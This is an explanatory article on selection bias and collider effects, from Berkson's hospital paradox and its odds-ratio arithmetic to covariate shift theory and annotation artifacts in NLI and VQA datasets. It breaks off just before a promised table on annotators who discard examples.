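# Selection bias and collider effects: correlations that exist in a dataset but not in the population

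## How selection creates a correlation the population does not have

Selection bias occurs when the cases in a dataset differ systematically from the cases it is used to draw conclusions about. Most people know that it can distort averages. For example, a telephone poll that reaches mostly retired people will give a wrong estimate of how the whole country intends to vote. Selection can also distort the relation between two variables, which is harder to notice. Two unrelated features can look strongly linked in a dataset because the process that selected the cases depended on both. Medical statisticians worked out this problem for hospital records in the 1940s. It also matters in machine learning, because a model can learn any correlation in its training data, including those created by the collection process.

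The *population* is all the cases that a claim or a model is about, so it depends on the claim. The *dataset* is the part of the population that someone has data on. *Healthcare utilization is a collider*, an introduction to the problem for researchers who reuse medical records, gives a constructed example. A class of medical students looks for a link between gout and rheumatoid arthritis, which the example assumes are unrelated. Half the class reads the charts of 10,000 randomly chosen patients and finds no association. The other half reads only the rheumatology clinic's charts, finds a negative association, and concludes that gout might protect against arthritis. These students calculated correctly, and their claim of a negative association would be true if it were only about the clinic's patients, but they are wrong to extend it to everyone else.

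The *selection variable* S equals 1 for every case that entered the dataset and 0 for every case that did not. The *selection probability* of a kind of case is the chance that such a case enters. The dataset contains only cases with S = 1, so analysing it fixes the value of S. Whether this does any harm depends on what causes S. In a causal graph, a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects, a *collider* is a variable at which the arrows from two or more causes meet. Fixing the value of a collider can make its causes correlated even when they are independent in the population. If two features both influence whether a case enters the dataset, S is a collider, and the correlation that selection creates between them is called *collider bias* or *Berkson's paradox*. It is one source of a *dataset-only correlation*, which holds among the selected cases but is absent, weaker or reversed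 in the population. A *confounder*, by contrast, is a common cause of two variables and correlates them in the population itself.

### A thousand items

Suppose two traits, A and B, each occur in 20% of 1,000 items and are independent, so an item with A is exactly as likely to have B as an item without it. Now suppose a dataset includes only the items that have at least one of the traits.

| Traits | Population | Dataset |
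|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 40 | 40 |
| Only A | 160 | 160 |
| Only B | 160 | 160 |
| Neither | 640 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 360 |

In the population, 40 of the 200 items with A have B, as do 160 of the 800 items without A. Both shares are 20%, so the correlation between the traits is zero. The dataset leaves out the 640 items with neither trait. The share with B is still 40 out of 200 among items with A, but it is 160 out of 160 among items without A. The correlation in the dataset is therefore −0.8, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relation.

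The correlation comes entirely from removing the 640 items that lacked both traits. Every remaining item without A must therefore have B. Someone who saw only the 360 remaining items would reasonably conclude that the two traits tend to exclude each other, and might look for a mechanism. In *Jumping to Conclusions*, Downey describes noticing as a college volleyball player that the shorter players on the team jumped higher, and wondering whether short legs gave some mechanical advantage. In the general population height and jumping ability are unrelated, but people who are neither tall nor good at jumping rarely play competitive volleyball.

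### Berkson's hospital patients

The paradox is named after Joseph Berkson, the head statistician of the Mayo Clinic. Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, examined a practice that medical statistics had borrowed from the laboratory. An experimenter splits animals into two groups, treats one, and counts the outcomes in a two-by-two table. Physicians drew up the same kind of table from patient records. But the experimenter forms the groups before any effect occurs, whereas an investigator using hospital records starts counting after everything has happened, including whatever brought each patient to the hospital.

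Berkson used diabetes and cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gall bladder, as his example. Many physicians at the time believed the two were connected, and some removed the gall bladder to treat diabetes. Berkson imagined a population in which 1% of people have diabetes, 3% have cholecystitis, and neither condition affects the chance of having the other. People with either disease are more likely than others to enter a hospital. Kraus summarised the argument in 1954 in *The Use of Hospital Data in Studying the Association Between a Characteristic*. In that summary, Berkson compared diabetic patients with a control group of patients who had refractive errors of the eye, and showed that an association with gall bladder disease could appear in the hospital with none in the population. Combining the independent chances of admission for each condition was enough to produce the association.

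Downey works through a simplified version with the same two disease rates, assuming that someone with one of the diseases has a 5% chance of appearing in the hospital sample and someone with neither has a 1% chance. A person with both has two independent 5% chances, which combine to 9.75%. In a population of one million, 300 people have both diseases, 9,700 have only diabetes, 29,700 have only cholecystitis and 960,300 have neither. Multiplying each group by its admission rate gives an expected 29 patients with both diseases, 485 with only diabetes, 1,485 with only cholecystitis and 9,603 with neither. In this sample, cholecystitis occurs in about 5.7% of the diabetic patients and 13.4% of the others.

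Both figures are well above the 3% in the population, because cholecystitis brings people to the hospital. Cholecystitis makes more difference to people who have no other reason to go. It multiplies the chance of admission by five for someone without diabetes, from 1% to 5%, but only about doubles it for someone with diabetes, from 5% to 9.75%. The *odds ratio*, a measure of association between two yes/no variables that equals 1 when there is none, is 1 in the population and 0.39 in the hospital. The 0.39 follows from the four admission rates alone. The association appears even though this hospital selects much less strictly than the rule in the thousand-item example, admitting over 9,600 people with neither disease.

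Kraus thought the danger was real for pairs of active diseases, but pointed out that nobody had tested the assumption that having two conditions raises the chance of admission. Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias* reports a 1979 test by the epidemiologist David Sackett. He interviewed random samples of the general population to find out who had respiratory disease and who had locomotor disease, then looked separately at those who had been in hospital in the previous six months. The odds ratio between the two diseases was 1.06 in the general population and 4.06 among the recently hospitalised.

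Sackett's association is positive and Downey's is negative. The sign depends on how much a second condition adds to the chance of admission for someone who already has the first, and in Sackett's sample it evidently added a great deal. This makes the bias hard to predict without data. Catalog of Bias also describes two case-control studies of malaria and salmonella infection in hospitalised children, which used the same kind of cases but different controls. Malaria appeared to protect against salmonella when the controls had no infection (odds ratio 0.4), but appeared to be a risk factor when they had some other bacterial infection (odds ratio 1.9).

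Some hospital samples are still useful, and Kraus wrote partly to counter what seemed excessive suspicion of them after Berkson's paper. Suppose that in a population of a million, 60% of people smoke, whether or not they have lung cancer, and that half of all lung cancer patients are in hospital at a given time, against 0.5% of everyone else. Lung cancer patients then make up 0.1% of the population but about 9% of the hospital sample. Yet 300 of the 500 cancer patients in the sample smoke, as do 2,997 of the 4,995 controls, which is 60% of each group. Admission depends on the illness and, given the illness, smoking makes no difference to it, so S is not a collider and the sample shows no false association.

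Selection can also hide a real association if smoking causes some of the diseases in the control group. Kraus altered the example so that 80% of lung cancer patients smoke, against 60% of other people, and so that 1.4% of smokers without lung cancer are in hospital, against 0.5% of nonsmokers as before. Among the hospital patients, 80.0% of the cancer cases and 80.8% of the controls smoke, so the real association disappears. Something similar seems to have happened in a hospital study of bladder cancer that Catalog of Bias cites. The study found very little association with smoking, a known cause of the disease, and its investigators then noticed that both patients and controls smoked far more than the general population.

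### Chance, confounding and causation

A correlation in a dataset may have other origins, and they call for different responses.

A correlation that appears in a sample but not in the population may be due to chance. If two traits are independent in the population, their correlation in a random sample of 100 cases will typically be about 0.1 away from zero. With 10,000 cases, the typical distance shrinks to about 0.01. Collider bias does not shrink as the sample grows. If the keep-if-either rule is applied to ten million items instead of a thousand, the correlation among those kept is still −0.8, and the margin of error is so small that the result looks beyond dispute. A significance test would correctly rule out chance as the explanation.

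A confounded correlation also persists however much data is collected, but it exists in the population. Age, for instance, raises the risk of many diseases, so two diseases with no influence on each other will tend to occur in the same people, whether or not those people are in hospital. Researchers can use this correlation to predict one disease from the other throughout the population, but to find out whether one causes the other they have to remove it, normally by adjusting for age, which means comparing only people of similar age. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* notes in a discussion of regression models that adjusting for a confounder is correct, while adjusting for a collider can create a spurious association. Selecting on a collider amounts to adjusting for it before the analysis begins.

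Confounding and selection can act on the same pair of variables. Among about 1,400 young Americans, Downey found a correlation of 0.73 between scores on the verbal and mathematical halves of the SAT, a college admission test. Schooling and general ability presumably affect both scores. Downey then imagined a university that admits only applicants with a combined score of at least 1,320. Among the 95 people who met the requirement, the correlation was −0.33. With a cutoff of 1,200 it was about zero, so the two skills would look unrelated at that university even though they are strongly correlated among all the test takers. A lack of correlation in selected data therefore doesn't prove that the population has none.

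A causal link differs from all of these because changing the cause changes the effect. If smoking causes lung cancer, people who stop smoking change their risk. In the thousand-item example, giving trait A to an item that has only B does not remove B, even though only 20% of the items with A in the dataset have B, compared with 100% of those without A. Likewise, if the association between gall bladder disease and diabetes came only from looking at hospital patients, removing the gall bladder would do nothing for the diabetes.

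### Why a held-out test set shows the same correlation

The standard safeguard in machine learning against patterns that do not generalise is to split the data at random, train the model on one part and measure its accuracy on the other. This works well against chance patterns in the training part, which are unlikely to recur in the test part, but it gives no protection against a correlation that selection produced.

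Suppose a developer trains a model to predict B from A using the 360 items, with a random split of 288 for training and 72 for testing. On average, the test set will contain 8 items with both traits, 32 with only A and 32 with only B. The best rule the model can learn is to answer "B" when A is absent and "no B" when A is present. This rule gets 64 of the 72 test items right, or 89%. On the original 1,000 items, it gets only 320 right, or 32%, while answering "no B" every time would get 80%. The rule is wrong on all 640 items with neither trait, but no split could have put them in the test set because they were never in the developer's data.

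A rule of this sort is a *shortcut*, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions, such as those of the real world. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the positions no longer matched the categories, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned to classify the pictures by position instead of shape.

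A random split guarantees that the training and test sets come from the same distribution. According to Geirhos and colleagues, this requires both sets to have the same data-generating mechanism and the same sampling mechanism. The sampling mechanism includes the selection rule, so every item in both sets has S = 1. On such data, a rule that uses position and a rule that uses shape score equally well, so a developer cannot tell from the scores which one the network has learned.

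Larger datasets do not solve this either. Geirhos and colleagues observe that shortcuts remain available even when datasets grow by orders of magnitude, because large, varied datasets still contain systematic biases. Not all of these shortcuts come from selection. Cows do mostly stand on grass, so a classifier that looks for grass relies on a real relation, though it fails on the occasional cow on a beach. The rule learned from the 360 items fails on most of the items it is applied to, because the relation it relies on exists only in those 360.

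## Working out what a given selection rule does

Someone who knows how a dataset is collected can often predict the correlations the collection process will create before training any model. The analyst first draws the causal graph, including the selection variable S, to see which variables influence entry into the dataset. The analyst then writes down the selection probability of each kind of case and calculates the sign and size of the effect.

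### Drawing the graph

An arrow runs into S from every variable that changes a case's chance of entering the dataset, including variables that nobody recorded. Finding these arrows mostly means learning how people assembled the data. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) advise researchers to begin by reconstructing the full story of a dataset: who the subjects were, whom the collectors left out, and who produced the labels.

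The next task is to decide whether the image X causes the label Y or the other way round. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image first. The outline that a radiologist draws around a tumour would change, so the image causes that label. A pathology result would stay the same, so the arrow runs from the disease to the image. Their example is a set of close-up images of skin lesions labelled with biopsy results. Doctors order a biopsy only if a lesion looks suspicious, which adds an arrow from the image to S and makes harmless-looking lesions scarce in the data.

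Sometimes it helps to give different parts of an image their own nodes. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, separate the features that a disease causes from the features that reveal a patient's subgroup, such as age or sex. They call the data unbiased if the subgroup features add nothing to the prediction of the label once the disease features are known. This condition fails if the disease looks different across subgroups, if it is more common in one of them, or if annotators label them differently. Selection can create a difference in prevalence. If sick men and healthy women are especially likely to enter a dataset, sex will predict the disease there even if it does not in the population.

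### From selection probabilities to an odds ratio

The graph shows whether S is a collider, but not whether the resulting correlation is positive or negative, or how strong it is. For that the analyst needs numbers. Let A and B be two yes/no variables, and let s(a,b) be the selection probability of a case with A = a and B = b. For example, s(1,0) is the chance that a case with A but not B enters the dataset. Bayes' rule gives the share of each kind of case in the dataset:

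P(a,b | S=1) = P(a,b) × s(a,b) / P(S=1)

A fraction P(a,b) of the population has A=a and B=b, and a fraction s(a,b) of those cases enter the dataset. Dividing the product P(a,b)s(a,b) by P(S=1), the fraction of the whole population that enters, makes the four shares add up to 1. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) uses the same relation in reverse to work out the population from the selected data when the selection probabilities are known.

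The odds ratio between A and B is P(1,1) × P(0,0) divided by P(1,0) × P(0,1). If each of these four shares is replaced by its value in the dataset, P(S=1) appears twice above the line and twice below it, and cancels. What remains is:

odds ratio in the dataset = odds ratio in the population × s(1,1)s(0,0) / [s(1,0)s(0,1)]

The fraction at the end can be called the *selection factor*. It depends on the selection rule, not on how common A and B are. In Downey's version of Berkson's hospital, the four admission rates give 0.0975 × 0.01 / (0.05 × 0.05), which equals the 0.39 found earlier by counting patients. Multiplying all four probabilities by the same number does not change the factor, so the analyst needs only their relative sizes. A survey that 2% of people answer can therefore be as free of this bias as one that 80% answer.

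The table applies three selection rules to the thousand items from the previous section, in which A and B each occur in 20% of them and are independent. It lists the probabilities and the expected numbers of items for both traits, only A, only B and neither, in that order.

| Selection rule | Selection probabilities | Items kept | Share with B, among items with A | Share with B, among items without A | Odds ratio |
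|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each trait doubles the chance | 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 32, 64, 64, 128 | 33% | 33% | 1 |
| Each trait adds 0.4 to the chance | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 36, 80, 80, 64 | 31% | 56% | 0.36 |
| Only the two traits together raise the chance | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 36, 16, 16, 64 | 69% | 20% | 9 |

Both traits affect selection under all three rules, so the graph is the same each time, with S as a collider. But the dataset shows no correlation under the doubling rule, a negative correlation under the adding rule, and a positive correlation under the rule that requires both traits.

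The selection factor is 1 when A multiplies the chance of entry by the same amount whether or not B is present. The doubling rule meets this condition. Under the adding rule, A multiplies the chance by 5 for an item without B (from 0.1 to 0.5) but by 1.8 for an item with B (from 0.5 to 0.9). Admissions to Downey's hospital follow the same pattern. When only the pair of A and B raises the chance, A makes no difference without B and multiplies the chance by nine with B. Sackett's hospital data, with a selection factor of about 3.8, must have been closer to this last pattern.

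A positive or neutral result is sometimes impossible because no probability can exceed 1. If items with neither trait have a 0.2 chance of entering the dataset and items with exactly one have a 0.6 chance, items with both would need a chance of 1.8 to keep the odds ratio at 1. Even if every item with both traits enters, the selection factor is only 0.56. This is why rules that accept an item for any one of several good reasons usually produce negative correlations.

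Under the doubling rule, the traits are negatively correlated among the rejected items. Of the 712 items the rule is expected to reject, 8 have both traits, 96 have only A, 96 have only B and 512 have neither, which gives an odds ratio of 0.44. This correlation is absent from both the population and the accepted items.

The formula also covers traits that are related in the population. If the true odds ratio is 3 and the adding rule selects the data, the odds ratio in the dataset will be 1.08, and most analysts would conclude that the traits are unrelated. If only one of the two traits affects selection, the factor is 1 and the odds ratio in the dataset matches the true one, as in Kraus's first lung cancer example.

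### What a predictor learns

A model trained to predict Y from X normally aims at a probability, not an odds ratio. With enough data and enough flexibility, it converges to P(Y | X, S=1), the frequency of Y among the selected cases with the same X. If Y is a yes/no variable, the formula for the shares gives a simple relation between this quantity and the one the developer wants. It is easiest to write with odds, the probability of yes divided by the probability of no:

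odds of Y given x in the dataset = odds of Y given x in the population × s(x,1) / s(x,0)

The ratio s(x,1)/s(x,0) is how many times as likely a positive case is to enter the dataset as a negative case with the same features. Whether and how the model goes wrong depends on this ratio.

If selection depends on X only, the ratio is 1 for every x, and the model converges to the right answer. *An Improved Categorization of Classifier's Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias* (Fan, Davidson and colleagues, 2005) describes a company that models how customers respond to an offer, using past recipients it chose by their known characteristics before it could see their responses. In the thousand-item population, keeping 90% of the items with A and 10% of the others raises the share of items with A from 20% to 69%, but B still occurs in 20% of the items with A and 20% of those without.

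If selection depends on Y only, the ratio is the same for every x, so the odds are wrong by a constant factor. Keeping 90% of the items with B and 10% of the others multiplies the odds by nine, and the model predicts a 69% probability of B instead of 20%, whether or not A is present. The odds ratio and the ranking of cases from least to most likely remain correct. *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) gives graphical methods for reducing or removing the effect of selection, and conditions under which the odds ratio stays correct despite it.

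The direction of this error can be hard to guess, for example in income surveys. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, use the example of a study of a training programme in which people with higher earnings report them more often, which makes estimates too high. Fan and colleagues suppose that people with higher incomes are less willing to answer, which makes estimates too low.

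The training example also shows why selection on Y can distort the apparent effect of X even when X does not directly influence who reports. Earnings depend on training and on many unrecorded factors, such as experience and family connections. This makes earnings a collider, and selecting people by their earnings partly fixes its value. People in the data who had no training will therefore tend to have had some other advantage. Assigning the training at random would not prevent this, because the selection happens afterwards.

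Developers sometimes select on Y deliberately. If 1% of patients have a disease, a developer may keep all of them and an equal number of healthy patients. A positive case is then 99 times as likely to enter the dataset as a negative one. When the trained model predicts a 50% chance of disease, the correct figure in the clinic is 1%, and a prediction of 90% corresponds to about 8%. Castro and colleagues warn that such balancing can introduce this kind of shift as a side effect. Because the ratio is known, the developer can correct the model's predictions by dividing their odds by 99.

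If selection depends on both X and Y, the ratio generally varies with x, and the model can learn a relation that does not exist in the population. Under the adding rule in the table, it will predict a 31% probability of B for items with A and 56% for items without. The doubling rule leaves the odds ratio at 1, but the model still overestimates the probability of B, predicting 33% instead of 20%.

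The remaining case is easy to mistake for selection on X only. Suppose a study is looking for the causes of a disease in a region of 1,000 people, half of whom live near the clinic. In each half, 20% of people have a family history of the disease. The disease affects 30% of people with a family history and 5% of the others, which is 10% overall, and distance from the clinic has no effect on it. Everyone who lives nearby enrols. Among those who live far away, everyone with a family history enrols, but only 10% of the others do.

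The study enrols all 500 people who live nearby, and 50 of them (10%) have the disease. It also enrols 140 people who live far away. Of these, 100 have a family history, and 30 of them have the disease. The other 40 have no family history, and 2 of them have the disease. In total, 32 of the 140 (about 23%) have it. If the researchers did not record family history, a model trained on the data will predict more than twice the risk for people who live far from the clinic. Nobody chose whether to enrol based on having the disease, but family history influenced both the disease and enrolment, so ill people were overrepresented among those who came from far away.

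Comparing the dataset's features with the population's does not reveal which of these cases applies, as Tasche points out in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022), which also extends the odds formula to any number of classes. Someone with unlabelled data from the population can see that its features are distributed differently from the dataset's, but selection on X and selection on Y can both cause such a difference. Models that assume one or the other tend to give clearly different estimates, and choosing between them requires knowledge of how the data arose.

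### When the selected data are enough

A population quantity is *recoverable* if the analyst can compute it from the selected data alone, given the causal graph. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that P(Y | X) is recoverable if and only if Y is independent of S given X, meaning that among cases with the same X, learning that a case entered the dataset does not change the probability of Y. Of the four selection rules, only selection on X alone meets this condition.

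One direction of the proof is short. If Y is independent of S given X, then P(Y | X, S=1) equals P(Y | X) by definition, so the frequencies in the dataset are already correct. The other direction requires showing that no method could recover P(Y | X) from the dataset. Bareinboim and colleagues do this by constructing two populations that agree with the graph and produce identical datasets but have different values of P(Y | X).

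Selection on Y can make two different populations look the same in the dataset. In one population, Y occurs in half of all cases regardless of X, and the collector keeps 90% of the cases with Y and 10% of those without. In the other, Y occurs in 90% of cases regardless of X, and the collector ignores Y when choosing cases. Y then occurs in 90% of the cases in both datasets, at every value of X. Both populations are compatible with a graph that has an arrow from Y to S, because an arrow allows an effect without requiring one. An analyst with only the dataset and the graph therefore cannot tell whether Y occurs in 50% or 90% of the population, even with more data collected in the same way.

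The theorem concerns what the graph guarantees. Even if the condition fails, several effects in a particular population could cancel so that P(Y | X, S=1) equals P(Y | X). The proof shows that they would have to cancel exactly, which an analyst could not confirm from the selected data.

To check the condition on a graph, the analyst traces every path between Y and S, following arrows in either direction, and determines whether fixing X blocks each one. A path is blocked if it passes through a fixed variable that is not a collider on that path. It is also blocked if it contains a collider and neither the collider nor any of its effects is fixed. In the clinic example, the path runs from the disease to family history and on to enrolment. Family history is not a collider on this path, and nobody recorded it, so it cannot be fixed and the path stays open.

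Fixing X can also open a path. Suppose older people are more likely to answer a health survey, which records only exercise (X) and heart disease (Y). Older people exercise less, and occupation affects both exercise and heart disease. No variable directly causes both heart disease and answering the survey. But exercise is a collider between age and occupation, so among people who exercise, the older ones are more likely to have an occupation that encourages it. Since the survey contains too many older people, those in it who exercise have an unrepresentative mix of occupations, and therefore an unrepresentative rate of heart disease. Bareinboim and colleagues list a graph of this shape among those from which P(Y | X) is not recoverable.

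Recording more variables can help in both examples. If the survey also records age, fixing it blocks the path and gives the correct frequency of heart disease for each combination of age and exercise. In the clinic study, recording family history would give the right rates of disease, 30% and 5%, at either distance. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, recommends including every variable that affects selection among the model's inputs, even those with no direct effect on Y. For example, a model of a treatment's side effects should include all the information doctors used to decide whom to treat.

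However, this changes what the model predicts. Calculating the risk for people who live far from the clinic, averaged over family history, also requires knowing what share of them have a family history. In the selected data that share is 100 out of 140, which is too high. With the correct share of 20% from an outside source, the risk is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

### Selection on features only

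A model can still go wrong when the data satisfy the condition for recoverability. Selection on X changes which values of X are common in the dataset. If the model is too simple to fit the true relation everywhere, it will fit it best where most of the data are.

Suppose Y = X², X can be 0, 1 or 2, and the model must be a straight line. If almost all the selected cases have X equal to 0 or 1, the best line is close to Y = X, which predicts 2 at X = 2, where the true value is 4. If almost all of them have X equal to 1 or 2, the best line is close to Y = 3X − 2, which predicts −2 at X = 0, where the true value is 0. Every Y value in both datasets is correct. A model that could fit a curve would find the same one from either dataset, given a few cases at the third value of X.

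Zadrozny initially attributed this sensitivity to the learning algorithm. She distinguished *local* learners, which depend only on P(Y | X) as the data grow, from *global* learners, which also depend on the distribution of X. She tested four algorithms on census records, making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training data as older people, and measured the errors on an unselected test set. For logistic regression, which she had classed as local, the gap between training on selected and unselected data shrank as the training set grew. For naive Bayes, which assumes that the features are independent of each other given the label, the error after training on selected data rose with more training examples. For a support vector machine, which looks for a boundary that separates the classes, the gap persisted. A decision tree did well even though she had classed it as global.

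A year later, Zadrozny co-wrote a paper with Fan that revised this classification. They argued that the same algorithm can be local on one dataset and global on another, depending on whether the set of models it can produce includes the true relation. Logistic regression is unaffected by selection on X only if the true probabilities follow a logistic curve. A decision tree that splits on one feature at a time can only approximate a diagonal boundary with steps, so selection can affect where it places them. The revision fits the arithmetic of the straight-line example better than the original classification, but it is harder to apply because a developer seldom knows the true relation.

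Shimodaira (2000) had already reached a similar conclusion about maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* deals with *covariate shift*, a change in the distribution of X that leaves P(Y | X) the same, which selection on X only can produce. If the model cannot represent the true relation between X and Y, it is best with very large samples to reweight the cases so that the mix of X matches the population. If it can, ordinary unweighted fitting is best.

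This left open whether some method other than reweighting could do better, and what happens with limited data. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that if the model can represent the true relation, no algorithm improves on ordinary maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The fitted model's extra error in the population, compared with the true model, shrinks in proportion to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n. Here n is the number of selected cases, and the matrices I_S and I_T measure how precisely a typical case from the dataset and from the population, respectively, determines the model's parameters. Without selection the two matrices are equal, and the trace (Tr) is the number of parameters. Selection that makes informative cases rare increases the trace, so more data is needed to reach the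 same accuracy.

Ge and colleagues argue that their result is increasingly relevant because large modern models are flexible enough to represent almost any relation. This is a plausible reason to worry less about the straight-line problem, but the theorem does not establish it for large neural networks. The theorem assumes a fixed number of parameters and a fairly well-behaved fitting problem, and the worked examples are linear regression, logistic regression and a signal-recovery problem called phase retrieval. Ge and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that ordinary fitting can be suboptimal for a more flexible class of models whose complexity is not limited to a fixed number of parameters. They confirm that ordinary maximum likelihood is no longer the best choice when the model cannot represent the true relation.

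### Cases that can never enter

All of this assumes that every kind of case has some chance of being selected. Zadrozny requires the selection probability to be above zero for every x, and Cortes and colleagues make the same assumption for every combination of x and y. The assumption is needed because the analyst recovers the population shares by dividing each kind of case's share of the dataset by its selection probability. If a kind of case never enters the dataset, both numbers are zero, so the division can't recover its share of the population.

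The argument with two populations also applies here. A drug study that enrols only adults selects on age, which is a recorded feature, so the graph gives no reason for concern. But suppose the drug works equally well for adults in two populations, while it works well for children in one and badly for children in the other. The study would produce the same data in both, so no method could distinguish them from these data. A model trained on the data would still make predictions for children. Castro and colleagues therefore limit their reassurance about feature-based shifts to the range of variation that the training data cover.

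An assumption about the form of the relation can fill such a gap. If a physical law guarantees that Y rises in a straight line with X, measurements over part of the range determine the line over all of it. The proof by Ge and colleagues permits such extrapolation, because it assumes that the model contains the true relation and does not require the dataset to cover every x in the population. But the selected data cannot test the assumption in the region they don't cover. In the example with Y equal to X squared, the line Y = X perfectly fits a dataset with cases only at X = 0 and X = 1.

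*On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (Laforgue and Clémençon, 2019) shows how to combine samples that each leave out part of the population. The method requires knowing each sample's selection rule up to a constant. Together, the samples must cover the whole population and overlap enough to link them all. For example, data on adults from one hospital and on children from another cover all ages, but without any overlap they cannot be used to estimate the ratio of children to adults in the population.

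## When annotators write or choose the examples

The selection rules discussed so far acted on cases that already existed, such as patients. Many datasets for language systems instead contain text that people wrote for the dataset. Annotators are the people who write, choose or label the examples. An *annotation artifact* is a correlation between a feature and a label that comes from how annotators did this work. Some artifacts result from collider bias, while others arise without any selection.

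### Sentences written on request

The best-studied case is SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus. Each example pairs two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe how they collected the 570,152 pairs in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They hired about 2,500 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick"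 and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

This procedure produces equal numbers of the three labels, so guessing is right about a third of the time. The labels are also mostly correct. Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label about a tenth of the pairs, and at least three of the five annotators agreed on 98% of those pairs.

The task is meant to require both sentences, but in 2018 two research groups trained classifiers that saw only the hypothesis. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues used a classifier based on single words and pairs of adjacent words. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues reached 69.0% on the same test set with a neural network. On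 MultiNLI, a later dataset that workers wrote in the same way from more varied sources, both groups' classifiers got between 52% and 56%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

Certain words predicted the labels. In the sample Poliak and colleagues counted, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. "Tall" appeared in neutral hypotheses in 93% of its uses, and "instrument" in entailed ones in 90%. These words suggest how the workers wrote their captions. Most of the original captions describe people doing something, and a quick way to contradict them is to write that the person is asleep. To write a true caption, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument". To write one that might be true, they added a detail or a purpose, which made neutral hypotheses longer.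 Their median length was nine words, whereas 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer.

Gururangan and colleagues think the instructions contributed. The sample captions include "animals" and "outdoors", which both became signs of entailment, and the neutral sample adds a purpose, as many of the workers' neutral captions do. Even the words most strongly associated with a label are not very frequent, as they also point out, so the classifier's score comes from many small habits combined.

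Gururangan and colleagues tested whether ordinary models relied on these cues by splitting the test set into pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and pairs that it had got wrong. Three of the best models of the time, which saw both sentences, scored 92% to 93% on the first group and 69% to 73% on the second. This suggests that they used the cues heavily, but the gap is not an exact measure, because some pairs in the second group may be difficult for reasons other than misleading wording. All three models predate today's large language models.

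### Questions from people who could see the picture

In SNLI the annotators wrote sentences to fit a label, while in VQA (Visual Question Answering) they chose what to ask about a photograph, and other workers answered. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, report that for questions beginning "Do you see a", a program that answers "yes" without reading the rest of the question or looking at the picture is 87% accurate. For questions beginning "Is there a clock", the answer is yes 98% of the time, because people rarely think to ask about a clock unless there is one in the picture.

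The population here is all the pairings of a question with a picture that a system might have to answer. Whether somebody asks a question about a picture depends on both the question's wording and the picture's content, so S is a collider. Suppose the right answer to "Do you see a ...?" would be yes for 10% of all such pairings, which is odds of 1 to 9. If 87% of the answers to these questions in the dataset are yes, the odds there are about 6.7 to 1. By the odds formula from the previous section, a pairing with the answer yes was then about 60 times as likely to enter the dataset as one with the answer no.

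*Visual Dialog* (2016), a dataset of conversations about pictures, supports this explanation. Its questioners could not see the picture, and its bias towards yes was smaller. The comparison is not controlled, because these questioners were also holding a conversation with a partner.

Goyal and colleagues also tested whether models had learned such patterns. For each question, they asked workers to find a similar picture with a different answer, and they added these pairs to the dataset. The accuracy of a model given only the questions, trained on the original data, fell from 48.2% on the original questions to 41.4% on the balanced ones. The winner of the 2016 VQA competition, which used the pictures too, fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. Part of that fall is probably because the new pictures were harder, since workers chose them to differ only subtly from the old ones. When Goyal and colleagues retrained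 the winning model on the same amount of balanced data, it recovered about 2 of the 6 points.

### A model of annotators who discard examples

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a simple mathematical model of such biases. Let x be a feature, such as the word "amazing", and let the label y be 1 or 0, for instance for positive and negative reviews. In the population, half of the cases with x have label 1. An annotator draws a case at random. If it has feature x and label 0, the annotator discards it with probability r and draws again. Otherwise, the annotator keeps it.

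Let f be the share of the population with feature x, and let q be the probability that the case the annotator ends up keeping has both x and label 1. This can happen in two ways. The first draw may be such a case, with probability f/2. Or the first draw may have x and label 0 (probability f/2) and be discarded (probability r), after which the annotator starts again with the same chance q as before. So:

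q = f/2 + (fr/2) × q, which gives q = f / (2 − fr)

Let m be the probability that the kept case has feature x, whatever its label. The annotator can now also keep a case with label 0, which adds a term:

m = f/2 + (f/2)(1 − r) + (fr/2) × m, which gives m = f(2 − r) / (2 − fr)

Dividing q by m gives the share of label 1 among the kept cases with the feature:

P(y=1 | x) = 1 / (2 − r)

The frequency f cancels, so a rare word and a common word with the same r are equally skewed. The table starts from 200 cases with x, 100 labeled 1 and 100 labeled 0.

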